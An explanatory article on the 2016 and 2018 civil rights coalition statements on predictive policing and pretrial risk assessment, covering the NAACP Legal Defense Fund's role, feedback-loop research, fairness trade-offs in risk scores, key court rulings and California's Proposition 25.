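# The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Civil Rights Coalition Statements on Predictive Policing and Pretrial Risk Assessment

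## The Legal Defense Fund, its allies and the 2016 statement on predictive policing

Police departments and courts in the United States use statistical forecasts to help decide where officers patrol, whom they watch and who waits for trial in jail. Coalitions of civil rights groups have criticized these practices in two joint statements. "Predictive Policing Today: A Shared Statement of Civil Rights Concerns", published in 2016, covers software that forecasts crime for the police, and a 2018 statement covers risk scores for people awaiting trial. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of national advocacy groups, led both. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc. (LDF), a civil rights law organization, signed the 2018 statement but not the 2016 one.

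### LDF, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference

Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, led LDF from its founding in 1940, and its lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case against school segregation. LDF grew out of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a membership organization, and became independent of it in 1957, according to the University of Virginia's *NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF)*. An LDF fact sheet lists a separate board, program, staff, office and budget. People still confuse the two organizations. The NAACP sued LDF for trademark infringement in the 1980s and lost, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

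The confusion matters for the 2016 statement because its 17 signatories include the NAACP but not LDF. The ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), which is the full text of the statement, and the Leadership Conference's press release, *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), both list the signatories this way.

LDF was very probably a member of the Leadership Conference at the time. The Leadership Conference's *The Coalition* lists the NAACP and LDF as separate members today. A Leadership Conference (2017) letter dated 31 May, nine months after the statement, lists both Sherrilyn Ifill of LDF and Cornell William Brooks of the NAACP on the board of directors. But neither the text of the statement nor the press release credits LDF with any role in it. When LDF and the NAACP joined a public declaration against racism and hate in November 2016, Ifill and Brooks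 each signed for their own organization, as Common Dreams (2016) reported.

LDF was already pressing for police reform by other means. Its *Statement by the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc* (2015), written for a House Judiciary Committee hearing, asked Congress to require police departments that take federal money to publish data on their stops and uses of force by race, and to correct the disparities they found. The 2016 coalition made a similar request. LDF itself later fought a predictive policing program in Florida.

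### Some terms

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can direct their attention accordingly. Place-based systems mark areas on a map for extra patrols, and person-based systems list or score individuals. Kristian Lum and William Isaac give a person-based example in *To predict and serve?* (2016). In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". But most systems in use around 2016 forecast places, according to *Predictive Policing Systems*, an inventory by Upturn, a technology policy firm in Washington.

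Risk scores for the accused come later, after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the accused person goes home or stays in jail until trial (pretrial detention). Money bail is a sum the accused must pay or pledge to be released. A pretrial risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial.

Critics of both kinds of forecast worry about disparate impact, which arises when a rule or tool looks neutral but burdens one racial group more than others. The idea entered US employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which LDF won in 1971.

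### What the coalition asked for

The Leadership Conference mobilized the coalition, according to Free Press, one of the signatories (*Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing*, Common Dreams, 2016). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed. The signatories first criticized American policing itself, which they called "systemically biased against communities of color," and feared that computer forecasts would make it look impartial. They argued that police records mainly document how officers respond to the reports and situations that reach them, so forecasts built on those records would send still more enforcement to neighborhoods that already had too much.

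The signatories then set out six concerns, the longest of which was about secrecy. Vendors were seeking gag clauses, and some asked departments that wanted to try a product to first pledge officers' time to resisting public records requests. The signatories wanted the public to know what data a system used, what it predicted, how its algorithm worked and what the police would do with the results. They did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information. They also wanted independent experts to test each system's statistical validity and practical effects before any wide use, and to keep testing afterwards.

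The signatories also complained that the systems left out what communities need from the police besides less crime. Most accounted only for reported crime, not for public trust or the use of force, so a department could do damage in those areas without noticing. The signatories objected that departments were using forecasts to step up enforcement, when the same techniques might direct schooling, job training or health services to people at risk.

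The groups did not oppose prediction itself. Citing early experience in Chicago, they noted that police misconduct also follows patterns and that forecasts could identify officers who need training or support. Most departments had not tried this, although giving an officer unneeded training would not endanger anyone's life. The groups' remaining demand was for public audits of every system's racial impact, with results broken down by race and neighborhood, and for departments to address any disparities found.

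Under the Fourth Amendment, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and that suspicion must rest on specific facts about the individual. The signatories held that a computer's judgment is "never a further reason" for a stop, search or arrest, beyond the facts that produced the judgment. Suppose an officer sees a man trying car doors on a block that the software has flagged after several thefts. The officer can cite the man's behavior and, so far as they are relevant, the thefts. But the software derived the flag from those same thefts, so citing it too would count them twice. A "threat" score that nobody can explain is worse, because the officer can't state the facts behind it. This was the coalition's interpretation of the Constitution, not a court ruling.

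The signatories did not demand an outright ban. They came closest when they said that systems "engineered to support the status quo" had no place in policing, and when they rejected unexplained threat scores. But their demands for disclosure, testing and audits make sense only if some systems are used. Wade Henderson, then president of the Leadership Conference, spoke more bluntly in the press release of "fortune-teller policing".

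### Upturn's survey of police departments

Upturn helped draft the statement and released its own study, *Stuck in a Pattern*, on the same day. Its researchers surveyed the 50 largest US police departments and a few others that had considered the technology. *Stuck in a Pattern* reports that at least 20 of the 50 had used a predictive system and at least 11 more were exploring one. The lead author's summary, published by Upturn, adds that the researchers found a policy governing the use of these systems only in Chicago. Where the researchers could learn how officers used the forecasts, officers had increased enforcement in the places the software identified.

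Upturn's staff reviewed marketing material, contracts, news reports and documents released under public records laws for the inventory, but often could not establish which records a system used or what its vendor meant by accuracy. One company advertised that it predicted "more than twice as much crime" without stating the basis for comparison.

Upturn knew of only two rigorous, independent US studies of whether the tools reduce crime, both from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One examined an early version of the Chicago list and the other a tool built by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, and neither found a safety benefit. Several studies by developers of such systems did find benefits. Two programs are not enough to judge a whole field, and Upturn's firmer conclusion was that departments were adopting these products faster than anyone was evaluating them. Since Upturn also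 worked on the statement, its study is not independent support for the coalition's case.

### How biased records could steer patrols

An invented example illustrates the argument about biased data. Two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrols and, out of habit, send six to A and four to B. Each patrol records five offences wherever it goes. Police records show 30 offences in A and 20 in B, so A appears to have 50% more crime than B.

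Suppose the department assigns the next round of patrols in proportion to recorded crime. District A has 60 percent of the records, so it gets six patrols again, and the new records still show 30 offences in A and 20 in B. No officer has done anything wrong, yet the false gap never closes, because the number of recorded offences depends on the number of patrols. If the department instead sends every patrol to the "worst" district, the next round shows 50 offences in A and none in B. This is a feedback loop, in which predictions determine where police patrol and the records from those patrols are used to make the next predictions.

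Calls from victims weaken the loop, because people report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents of each district report another 20 offences per round, the first totals become 50 and 40, and a proportional rule based on the latest round shifts patrols slightly toward B. The next totals are about 48 and 42, and the gap keeps shrinking. But under the rule that sends every patrol to the district with the highest total, the totals move to 70 and 20, and the calls from B are too few to bring a patrol back.

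In the simplest case, with equal crime, equal reporting and proportional patrols, victims' reports would eventually correct the error, but they do not when real crime rates differ. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a mathematical model. An urn holds red and black balls that represent the recorded crimes of two districts. Each day the color of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. With equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols depends on the balls the urn started with. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the officer ends up going only to the 11 percent district.

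Adding residents' reports softens this outcome. The long-run share of patrols for the quieter district becomes

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ is that district's true share of crime and κ is the weight of residents' reports relative to the difference in what patrols discover. Take crime rates of 10 and 20 percent and give reports and patrol discoveries equal weight. Then λ is one third, κ is 3, and x comes to about 0.27. The busier district gets 73 percent of the patrols when 67 percent would match its crime, an error far smaller than the 100 percent it would get without reports.

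The same model also suggests a correction. If the police spend 90 percent of their time in one district, analysts discard 90 percent of the offences that patrols discover there, so that the records no longer reflect where the police patrol. In simulations, this worked for the urn model and for PredPol, a commercial place-based system. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and warned that the correction might fail otherwise.

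Victims and witnesses make around 80 percent of crime reports and police on the scene about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But willingness to call the police varies between communities, so crime records can misrepresent where crime occurs. This error may not be the one the coalition feared. In a simulation of Bogotá in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), districts where victims seldom reported crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted. Distrust of the police could thus leave a neighborhood with too little protection. Analysts cannot easily measure the error from the records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026)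 offers a way to flag areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but not to estimate the missing crime.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac published their study in October 2016, a few weeks after the coalition's statement, so the signatories could not have cited it. The researchers needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they estimated how many drug users lived in each grid square of Oakland, California. They did this by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population matched to the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

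The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake models, gives each grid square a background rate and raises it after each recorded crime, with the increase fading over time. It uses no information about race, but it would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about equal. In another run, Lum and Isaac increased the observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the extra records back into it. The forecast for the targeted squares rose increasingly far above the forecast for the others.

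PredPol replied that it avoids forecasting drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was a test case because an outside measure existed, and that any unevenly collected record would cause the same problem. That answer is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect would differ by crime. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look, and burglary reports much less, so the Oakland figures are a poor guide to a burglary forecast. The 20 percent increase was also an assumption. No police department acted on these forecasts, so the study cannot show what officers would have done with them.

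### The Los Angeles trial

A field experiment provides some of the evidence the simulation lacks. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which mentions the concerns of the ACLU and the NAACP in its first sentence, examined arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day patrol officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to visit when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police crime analyst chose them on the others, without the officers knowing which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims.

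Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which Brantingham and colleagues disclosed in the journal version. This tie is a reason to look closely at the numbers, which they published in full.

Across whole divisions, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise on algorithm days, but arrests inside the prediction boxes roughly doubled.

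| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts' boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to the algorithm's better targeting, since its boxes contained more crime and arrests per reported crime were level or lower. This explanation is plausible for burglary and car theft, but it would not persuade someone who shared the coalition's doubts, because it again relies on crime known to the police.

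Across the three divisions, Black people made up 82 of 169 arrests (about 49 percent) in the analysts' boxes and 182 of 326 (about 56 percent) in the algorithm's. The researchers' test, which compares arrests within each division, found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.40). With so few arrests in the boxes, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Because the trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, it could not reveal any bias common to both. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so records made on algorithm days were also available to the analysts. The result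 is therefore evidence against the prediction that a burglary forecast will quickly make arrests more racially skewed than an analyst's map does. It does not address the coalition's wider complaint about police records, and the researchers themselves thought "pessimism may be warranted" for systems built on arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

Comparing predictive software with ordinary practice is still useful because a department that drops its software must still decide where to send patrols. Semsar and colleagues made this comparison for Baltimore by simulating 300 days of patrols under PredPol's method and under simpler hot spot maps of past crime. Both methods produced feedback. PredPol's method was fairer by race on average in most settings, but the researchers warned that its bias grew faster and might exceed that of the older maps in a longer run. They gave every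 crime the same 40 percent chance of being reported, regardless of neighborhood, so the simulation omits the differences in reporting that distorted the Bogotá forecasts. In some of the Baltimore runs, the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods.

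## The 2018 statement on pretrial risk assessment

More than 450,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day, most of them because they cannot afford bail, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *The Failures of Money Bail and the Need to Abolish It* (2020). Reformers who wanted to end money bail needed another way for judges to decide whom to release, and many settled on risk scores. The Pretrial Justice Institute later said it had promoted the tools because it expected the data to show that people overwhelmingly succeed on release, which would lead courts to free more of them without payment. By mid-2018, New Jersey and North Carolina were among the states using such scores, as Route Fifty reported in *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018).

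On 30 July 2018, the Leadership Conference and more than 100 other organizations objected to pretrial risk assessment in "The Use of Pretrial 'Risk Assessment' Instruments: A Shared Statement of Civil Rights Concerns". They too wanted to abolish money bail, but they opposed replacing it with risk scores.

### How a checklist becomes a label

New York City's courts at the time used a tool simple enough to work through by hand. *An Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2007) sets out its six questions. Staff of the Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit under contract to the city, asked defendants about their community ties before the first court hearing and took the other answers from criminal records.

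| Question | Points for yes | Points for no |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the New York City area? | +3 | −2 |
| Working telephone? | +1 | −2 |
| Full-time job, school or training? | +1 | −1 or −2 |
| Someone expected at the hearing? | +1 | −1 |
| No earlier bench warrant (usually for missing court)? | +5 | −5 |
| No other open case? | +1 | −1 |

A score of 7 or more meant low risk, and the agency recommended release on recognizance, which is release on a promise to return, without payment. A score of 3 to 6 meant moderate risk, and 2 or less meant high risk and no recommendation for release. A woman with a local address, a telephone, a full-time job and no other open case, who expected nobody at the hearing, would have scored 10 and been rated low risk. One old bench warrant would have lowered her score to 0 and made her high risk.

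Research on past defendants can suggest how many points a warrant should add, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs. New York replaced this tool in November 2019 with one that scores people from 0 to 25. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) explains that some borderline scores lead to different recommendations depending on the charge. The designers assumed that judges would want more certainty before releasing someone accused of a violent felony, even though such people are more likely than others to return to court. The 2018 signatories had such choices in mind when they called the acceptable level of risk "fundamentally political".

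### LDF's part, and the six conditions

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the web page that carries the statement, lists 119 signatories, with LDF and the NAACP as separate entries. Monique Dixon, LDF's deputy director of policy, spoke for LDF on the press call and in the press release, the Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Dixon called it urgent to stop jailing people for being poor, but rejected risk scores as the remedy. She argued that biased policing in communities of color skews the data behind the scores, "making Black and Brown people look riskier than White people". Neither document credits LDF with drafting the statement. Reason's *As Bail Reforms Gain Steam, Civil Rights Groups Warn About Overreliance* carries a correction of Dixon's affiliation.

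The signatories took a position on two levels. They first urged courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using these tools at all. Where a court used one anyway, they asked it to meet six conditions, which the page numbers differently in its summary and its full text:

- The tool must help to reduce racial disparities, and no racial group may bear an undue burden of its errors.
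- It may recommend release but never detention. Anyone it does not recommend for immediate release gets a hearing.
- Nobody goes to jail or under supervision before trial without an individual, adversarial hearing, at which the accused has a lawyer and can contest the prosecution's evidence.
- The public and the defense can inspect the tool's factors, weights and thresholds, independent researchers validate it, and defense lawyers can challenge a client's score.
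- It reports the chance of success and not of failure, for example that 80 percent of similar people attended all their hearings over 18 months.
- Local people help to design and oversee it, and independent data scientists revalidate it at least once a year.

If an independent audit does not show that a tool has by itself reduced the number of people jailed before trial, the signatories want the court to stop using it until it is recalibrated. New York's current tool would meet some of the signatories' conditions. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports that the tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR) in 85 percent of cases, and that judges see how the points add up and the estimated chance of appearance. But judges also see the label "Not recommended for ROR," and the signatories would rather judges not see such results.

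The civil rights groups took a political risk by opposing both money bail and its most popular replacement. The American Bail Coalition, a bail bond industry group, responded to the press call with its own statement. The Leadership Conference Education Fund's *Here's Our Stance on Pretrial Justice System Reform* rejected that statement as a misinterpretation of the civil rights groups' views and said of money bail, "we take a position of abolition".

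### What the scores predict

A judge deciding on release wants to know whether the accused will flee or hurt someone. The available records seldom show either, so developers use a missed court date as a substitute for flight and a new arrest as a substitute for danger. In the press release, David Robinson of Upturn objected by asking, "risk of what?" In Siddiqi's data, a person was recorded as failing to appear if a judge issued a bench warrant at any hearing before the case ended, so someone who mixed up a date counts the same as someone who left the state. A year after the statement, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton also complained that many tools define flight and danger too broadly (Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

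Dixon's argument is about arrests. Suppose that 20 percent of people awaiting trial in each of two neighborhoods commit an offence, and that the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. The recorded rearrest rates will be 10 and 5 percent, and a tool that learns from these records will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous. Checking its forecasts against later arrests will not reveal the error, because the same policing produced those arrests, so good accuracy figures do not refute Dixon's argument. A real test would require a measure of offending that does not come from the police, which courts rarely have.

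The argument is weaker against a tool that predicts only court attendance, because courts, not patrol officers, record who turns up. Skewed policing can still affect its predictions through factors such as open cases and past convictions. But New York's current tool, which predicts attendance, recommended release on recognizance for 87 percent of Black people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people between 2021 and 2023. Goh and colleagues note that the tools shown to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people all predict rearrest. The signatories had written that a tool need not forecast arrests at all, and that leaving arrests out would remove the worst of the bias.

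### Two definitions of a fair score

The statement names two ways to measure whether a tool treats racial groups equally. Predictive parity means that people flagged as high risk are rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. Error rate balance means that the tool makes mistakes about each group equally often. An invented example with 1,000 people in each of two groups shows how a tool can satisfy one measure but not the other. In both groups, police rearrest 40 percent of the people flagged as high risk and 10 percent of the rest.

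| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Not flagged but rearrested | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged and not rearrested | 450 | 720 |
| Recorded rearrest rate | 25% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 750 = 40% | 120 of 840 ≈ 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 250 = 20% | 80 of 160 = 50% |

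A developer can truthfully say that the score means the same thing in both groups, even though, as a critic could point out, people who would not have been rearrested are almost three times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A than if they are in group B.

This is not a flaw of the chosen numbers. Let p be a group's recorded rearrest rate, v the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and m the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag. The correctly flagged make up p(1 − m) of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − v)/v people flagged wrongly. Dividing by the share who are not rearrested gives

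false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. Both kinds of fairness can hold at once only in special cases, such as equal recorded rates or perfect prediction.

A court could make the false positive rates match, for example by removing the flag from about 321 randomly chosen people in group A, which would bring that group's rate down to 14 percent. But then 22 percent of the unflagged people in group A would be rearrested, compared with 10 percent in group B, so "low risk" would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The tool would also miss 71 percent of the people in group A who were rearrested.

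The signatories left this conflict to each jurisdiction, asking it to choose a measure, or a combination, with advice from the community and independent data scientists. But they said avoiding false positives should count for far more than avoiding false negatives, because jailing the wrong person does more harm than releasing one. That favors attention to the 40 and 14 percent. Dixon's point complicates the choice further. If uneven policing produced part of the gap between 25 and 16 percent, even a score with perfect predictive parity is equal only as measured by the records.

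### What the courts have required

The statement's due process argument builds on the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors called Anthony Salerno the boss of the Genovese crime family, and a federal judge jailed him before trial after finding that no release conditions would keep the public safe. The Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which allowed this, but held that liberty is the norm and detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception".

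The Act kept the exception narrow. It limited the exception to serious charges and required a prompt hearing where the accused could have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. Prosecutors had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard though lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, that no conditions of release would protect others. The judge had to give written reasons, and the accused could appeal immediately. Thurgood Marshall, LDF's first leader and by then a justice, dissented, calling such laws consistent with "the usages of tyranny".

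The majority decided less than the signatories wanted. It upheld the Act against a challenge to the law as a whole, for which these safeguards had to be adequate in only some cases. The majority wrote that the safeguards "must attend" a hearing under the Act, but it did not settle whether every state must provide each of them. It also saw "nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime.

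The signatories would require a hearing before supervision as well as before detention. They would allow detention only for a substantial risk of intentional flight or, where the law permits, a credible danger to a specific person. The Court, by contrast, accepted a threat to "the community". The signatories would also start every hearing from a presumption of release on recognizance. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *The Need to Abolish Money Bail* also calls for a prompt adversarial hearing, a lawyer and an expedited appeal, but it asks for a presumption of release only for nonviolent crimes.

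Unlike *Salerno*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) involved an algorithm, although it concerned sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. The company that made COMPAS treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy.

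The court ruled against Loomis. He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and could argue that other information proved the score wrong. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as decisive on whether someone could be safely supervised in the community. It also required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports containing a score to include warnings that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies have found that such scores may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

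*Loomis* therefore gives the accused access to the inputs but not to the weights, and the signatories demand both. On the New York checklist, a woman who sees only her answers can correct one that counts somebody else's warrant against her. If the warrant is hers, she needs the weights to show that this one item changed her score by ten points and moved her from low risk to high risk. People awaiting trial can also argue, as Loomis could not, that no court has convicted them of the charge. But *Loomis* did not address pretrial decisions, and neither ruling requires courts to make a pretrial tool as open as the signatories want.

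### The Brooklyn bail fund's figures

The press release also included evidence that scores are wrong in practice. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund had paid bail for more than 3,000 New Yorkers. Its managing director, Rachel Foran, said that the city's tool "couldn't have gotten it more wrong". She said it had judged 88 percent of clients to be "moderate to high risk" and had not recommended their release, yet 95 percent made all their scheduled court dates.

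The two percentages do not contradict each other, because a rating of moderate or high risk did not mean that a person would probably miss court. Among people arrested in late 2003 and early 2004 and later released, Siddiqi found that 7 percent of the low-risk group, 14 percent of the moderate group and 21 percent of the group not recommended for release missed court. If those rates still applied and the fund's other clients were low risk, the forecast would have been that 13 to 19 percent of clients would miss court. The fund reported 5 percent, which is 8 to 14 percentage points better than that forecast, but a much smaller difference than the comparison of 88 with 95 suggests.

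The 88 percent is also close to what one would expect from any group of people who needed bail, because judges had already released many of the people the tool rated favorably. In Siddiqi's sample, about 83 percent of the people judges did not release on recognizance had a moderate-risk or not-recommended rating. In a Brooklyn supervised release program that deliberately took people unlikely to go free, almost 90 percent were not recommended for release or were at high risk of missing court, according to the Center for Court Innovation (2015).

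Selection could also help explain the good attendance. The fund described its clients as people who could not afford "even modest amounts" of bail, and judges may set modest bail for people they already expect to return. Reminders may have helped too, since Route Fifty reported Foran's 95 percent as the rate with phone reminders. The Vera Institute of Justice (2023) reported that the share of missed court dates across the city fell from 15 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2021 after a new law required reminders, though the pandemic disrupted the courts in the same period.

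The press release gives only an average attendance rate, so it can't be used to test the tool itself, which would require comparing attendance among the fund's low-, moderate- and high-risk clients. The figures are stronger evidence against money bail, because nearly all the clients returned to court even though they had not put up the money themselves.

### The Arnold Foundation's reply

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had created the widely used Public Safety Assessment, responded the next day. It said that it shared the coalition's aims of limited detention, transparency and less racial bias, but it objected to the claim that risk assessments let officials defer responsibility for deciding whom to detain. The foundation said that its tool gave judges information that they "can choose to consider — or not" and did not replace their discretion.

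This corrects a common misunderstanding, but it does not answer Dixon. If judges follow a skewed score, the skew affects who goes to jail, and if they ignore the score, it cannot reduce detention as the foundation had hoped.

A better argument for the tools is that they should be compared with judges deciding alone. The National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* makes this case. It notes that courts were already setting higher money bail for Black people and were less likely to release them on recognizance, and it argues that worries about bias in the tools should not deter their use.

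Goh and colleagues, with funding from the Arnold foundation's successor, compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 New York cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies, at nearly the same rate for each racial group, but judges granted it to 25 percent. Among those the tool recommended for it, judges released 43 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 26 percent of Black people on recognizance. The gap between Black and white people shrank from 17 to 9 percentage points once the researchers accounted for charges, criminal history and other factors.

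On these figures, following the tool's recommendations would have freed more people and left a smaller racial gap than the judges' decisions did. In a separate validation study, 90 percent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing and judges released attended every court date. Judges may have released the lower-risk people, however, so the rate could be lower among those they held. The judges had the tool's recommendations, so the figures do not show how judges would decide without a tool, and Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had looked at them. The results show that recommendations can be close to even-handed while the decisions that follow are not, because judges can disregard the recommendations.

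As an alternative to risk assessment tools, the coalition wanted a hearing in which the judge hears from a defense lawyer and makes the prosecution prove its case. New Jersey combined such hearings with risk scores. According to Reason, the score there never decides a case on its own. A prosecutor who wants someone detained must request a hearing and overcome a presumption of release, with a lawyer representing the accused.

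## Bail reform after the 2018 statement

In May 2017, the National Association for Public Defense and four other national organizations of defense lawyers called for risk tools in all American jurisdictions, describing them as "a necessary component of a fair pretrial release system". They dropped that demand in March 2019, eight months after the coalition's statement. Their revised *Joint Statement* (2019) supports a tool only where the views of local defense lawyers and affected communities make clear that it will reduce unnecessary detention and racial bias. Like the coalition, the five groups now ruled out using scores to justify detention. They said that "many thoughtful concerns" had come up since 2017, but did not mention the 2018 statement.

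The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), published on 7 February, was a fuller reversal. The institute had encouraged courts to adopt the tools, though never for ordering detention. It now also opposed using them to impose curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring. It wrote that some places that adopted the tools had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute admitted that it had heard the objections of civil rights organizations, researchers and affected people "about three years ago" but had not really listened. That was about 2017, before the coalition published its statement, so the institute was crediting a wider movement rather than one document.

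Activists who already agreed with the coalition gave the statement the clearest credit. In a guide for local organizers, the Community Justice Exchange (2019) said it had helped by "establishing a coordinated national call" to end money bail without adopting risk tools.

### Release rules in place of scores

Critics of the statement asked what should replace risk scores. David Robinson and Logan Koepke of Upturn, who had helped to develop the statement, offered an answer in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (December 2019). They proposed that the law release people automatically on some charges, such as misdemeanors, and presume release on most others. A judge who wanted to impose conditions would have to hold a hearing and choose the least restrictive ones. Prosecutors could seek detention only for a short list of serious charges, at a second and stricter hearing. Courts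 would also remind people of court dates, make it easy to reschedule, and help with transport and childcare.

The supportive services are also part of their case against the scores. Judges need to know what would happen if an accused person got help, but the scores forecast what happens without it, because developers built the tools on records from years when few accused people got any. Robinson and Koepke cite studies in which reminders cut missed court dates by as much as a third. In New York's old figures, 21 percent of people in the highest-risk group missed court. A cut of a third would have brought that down to 14 percent, the same as the moderate group.

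Robinson and Koepke wrote that the tools' effects remained unclear, citing a 2019 review that rated the evidence for reductions in detention as weak. Courts usually adopt a tool along with new rules, training and leadership, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. Robinson and Koepke conceded that their alternative could also have unintended results.

### California's Proposition 25

California nearly became the first state to replace money bail with risk scores. The ACLU of Northern California had sponsored the original version of Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) to reduce detention. According to SPUR (2020), a policy group in the San Francisco area, changes made late in the negotiations gave judges more discretion to jail people before trial. The ACLU of California then turned against the bill because it did not guarantee a substantial reduction in detention or provide enough due process,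 but the bill became law in 2018.

The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, paid for a campaign to force a referendum, according to the ACLU of California. The referendum became Proposition 25 on the November 2020 ballot, and a "yes" vote would have kept the law. Reason's *California Voters Will Decide Whether They Want To End Cash Bail* reported that the state Democratic Party and many of the state's top unions supported the measure. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) reported that criminal defense attorneys and the ACLU of Southern California joined the bail industry in opposing it. The ACLU of Northern California stayed neutral.

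Opponents on the left thought the replacement would be worse than money bail. Human Rights Watch (2020) predicted more pretrial incarceration, and The Bail Project, a nonprofit that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, called the law "a cure that is worse than the problem". Alice Huffman, the president of California's NAACP, feared that courts would discriminate even more against Black and Latino people. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 10 or Proposition 25. In its 2020 toolkit, LDF opposed both money bail and risk tools but did not mention either measure.

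Voters rejected Proposition 25, and money bail survived. Duara (2020), in *What the failure of Proposition 25 means for racial justice in California*, described the rejected law as letting each county use an algorithm to assess the risk of flight and reoffending. It is unclear from the result how many voters opposed it because they distrusted algorithms and how many simply wanted to keep bail. Reformers who voted no had hoped for a better law later, but in the meantime their votes helped preserve money bail, the system they most wanted to abolish.

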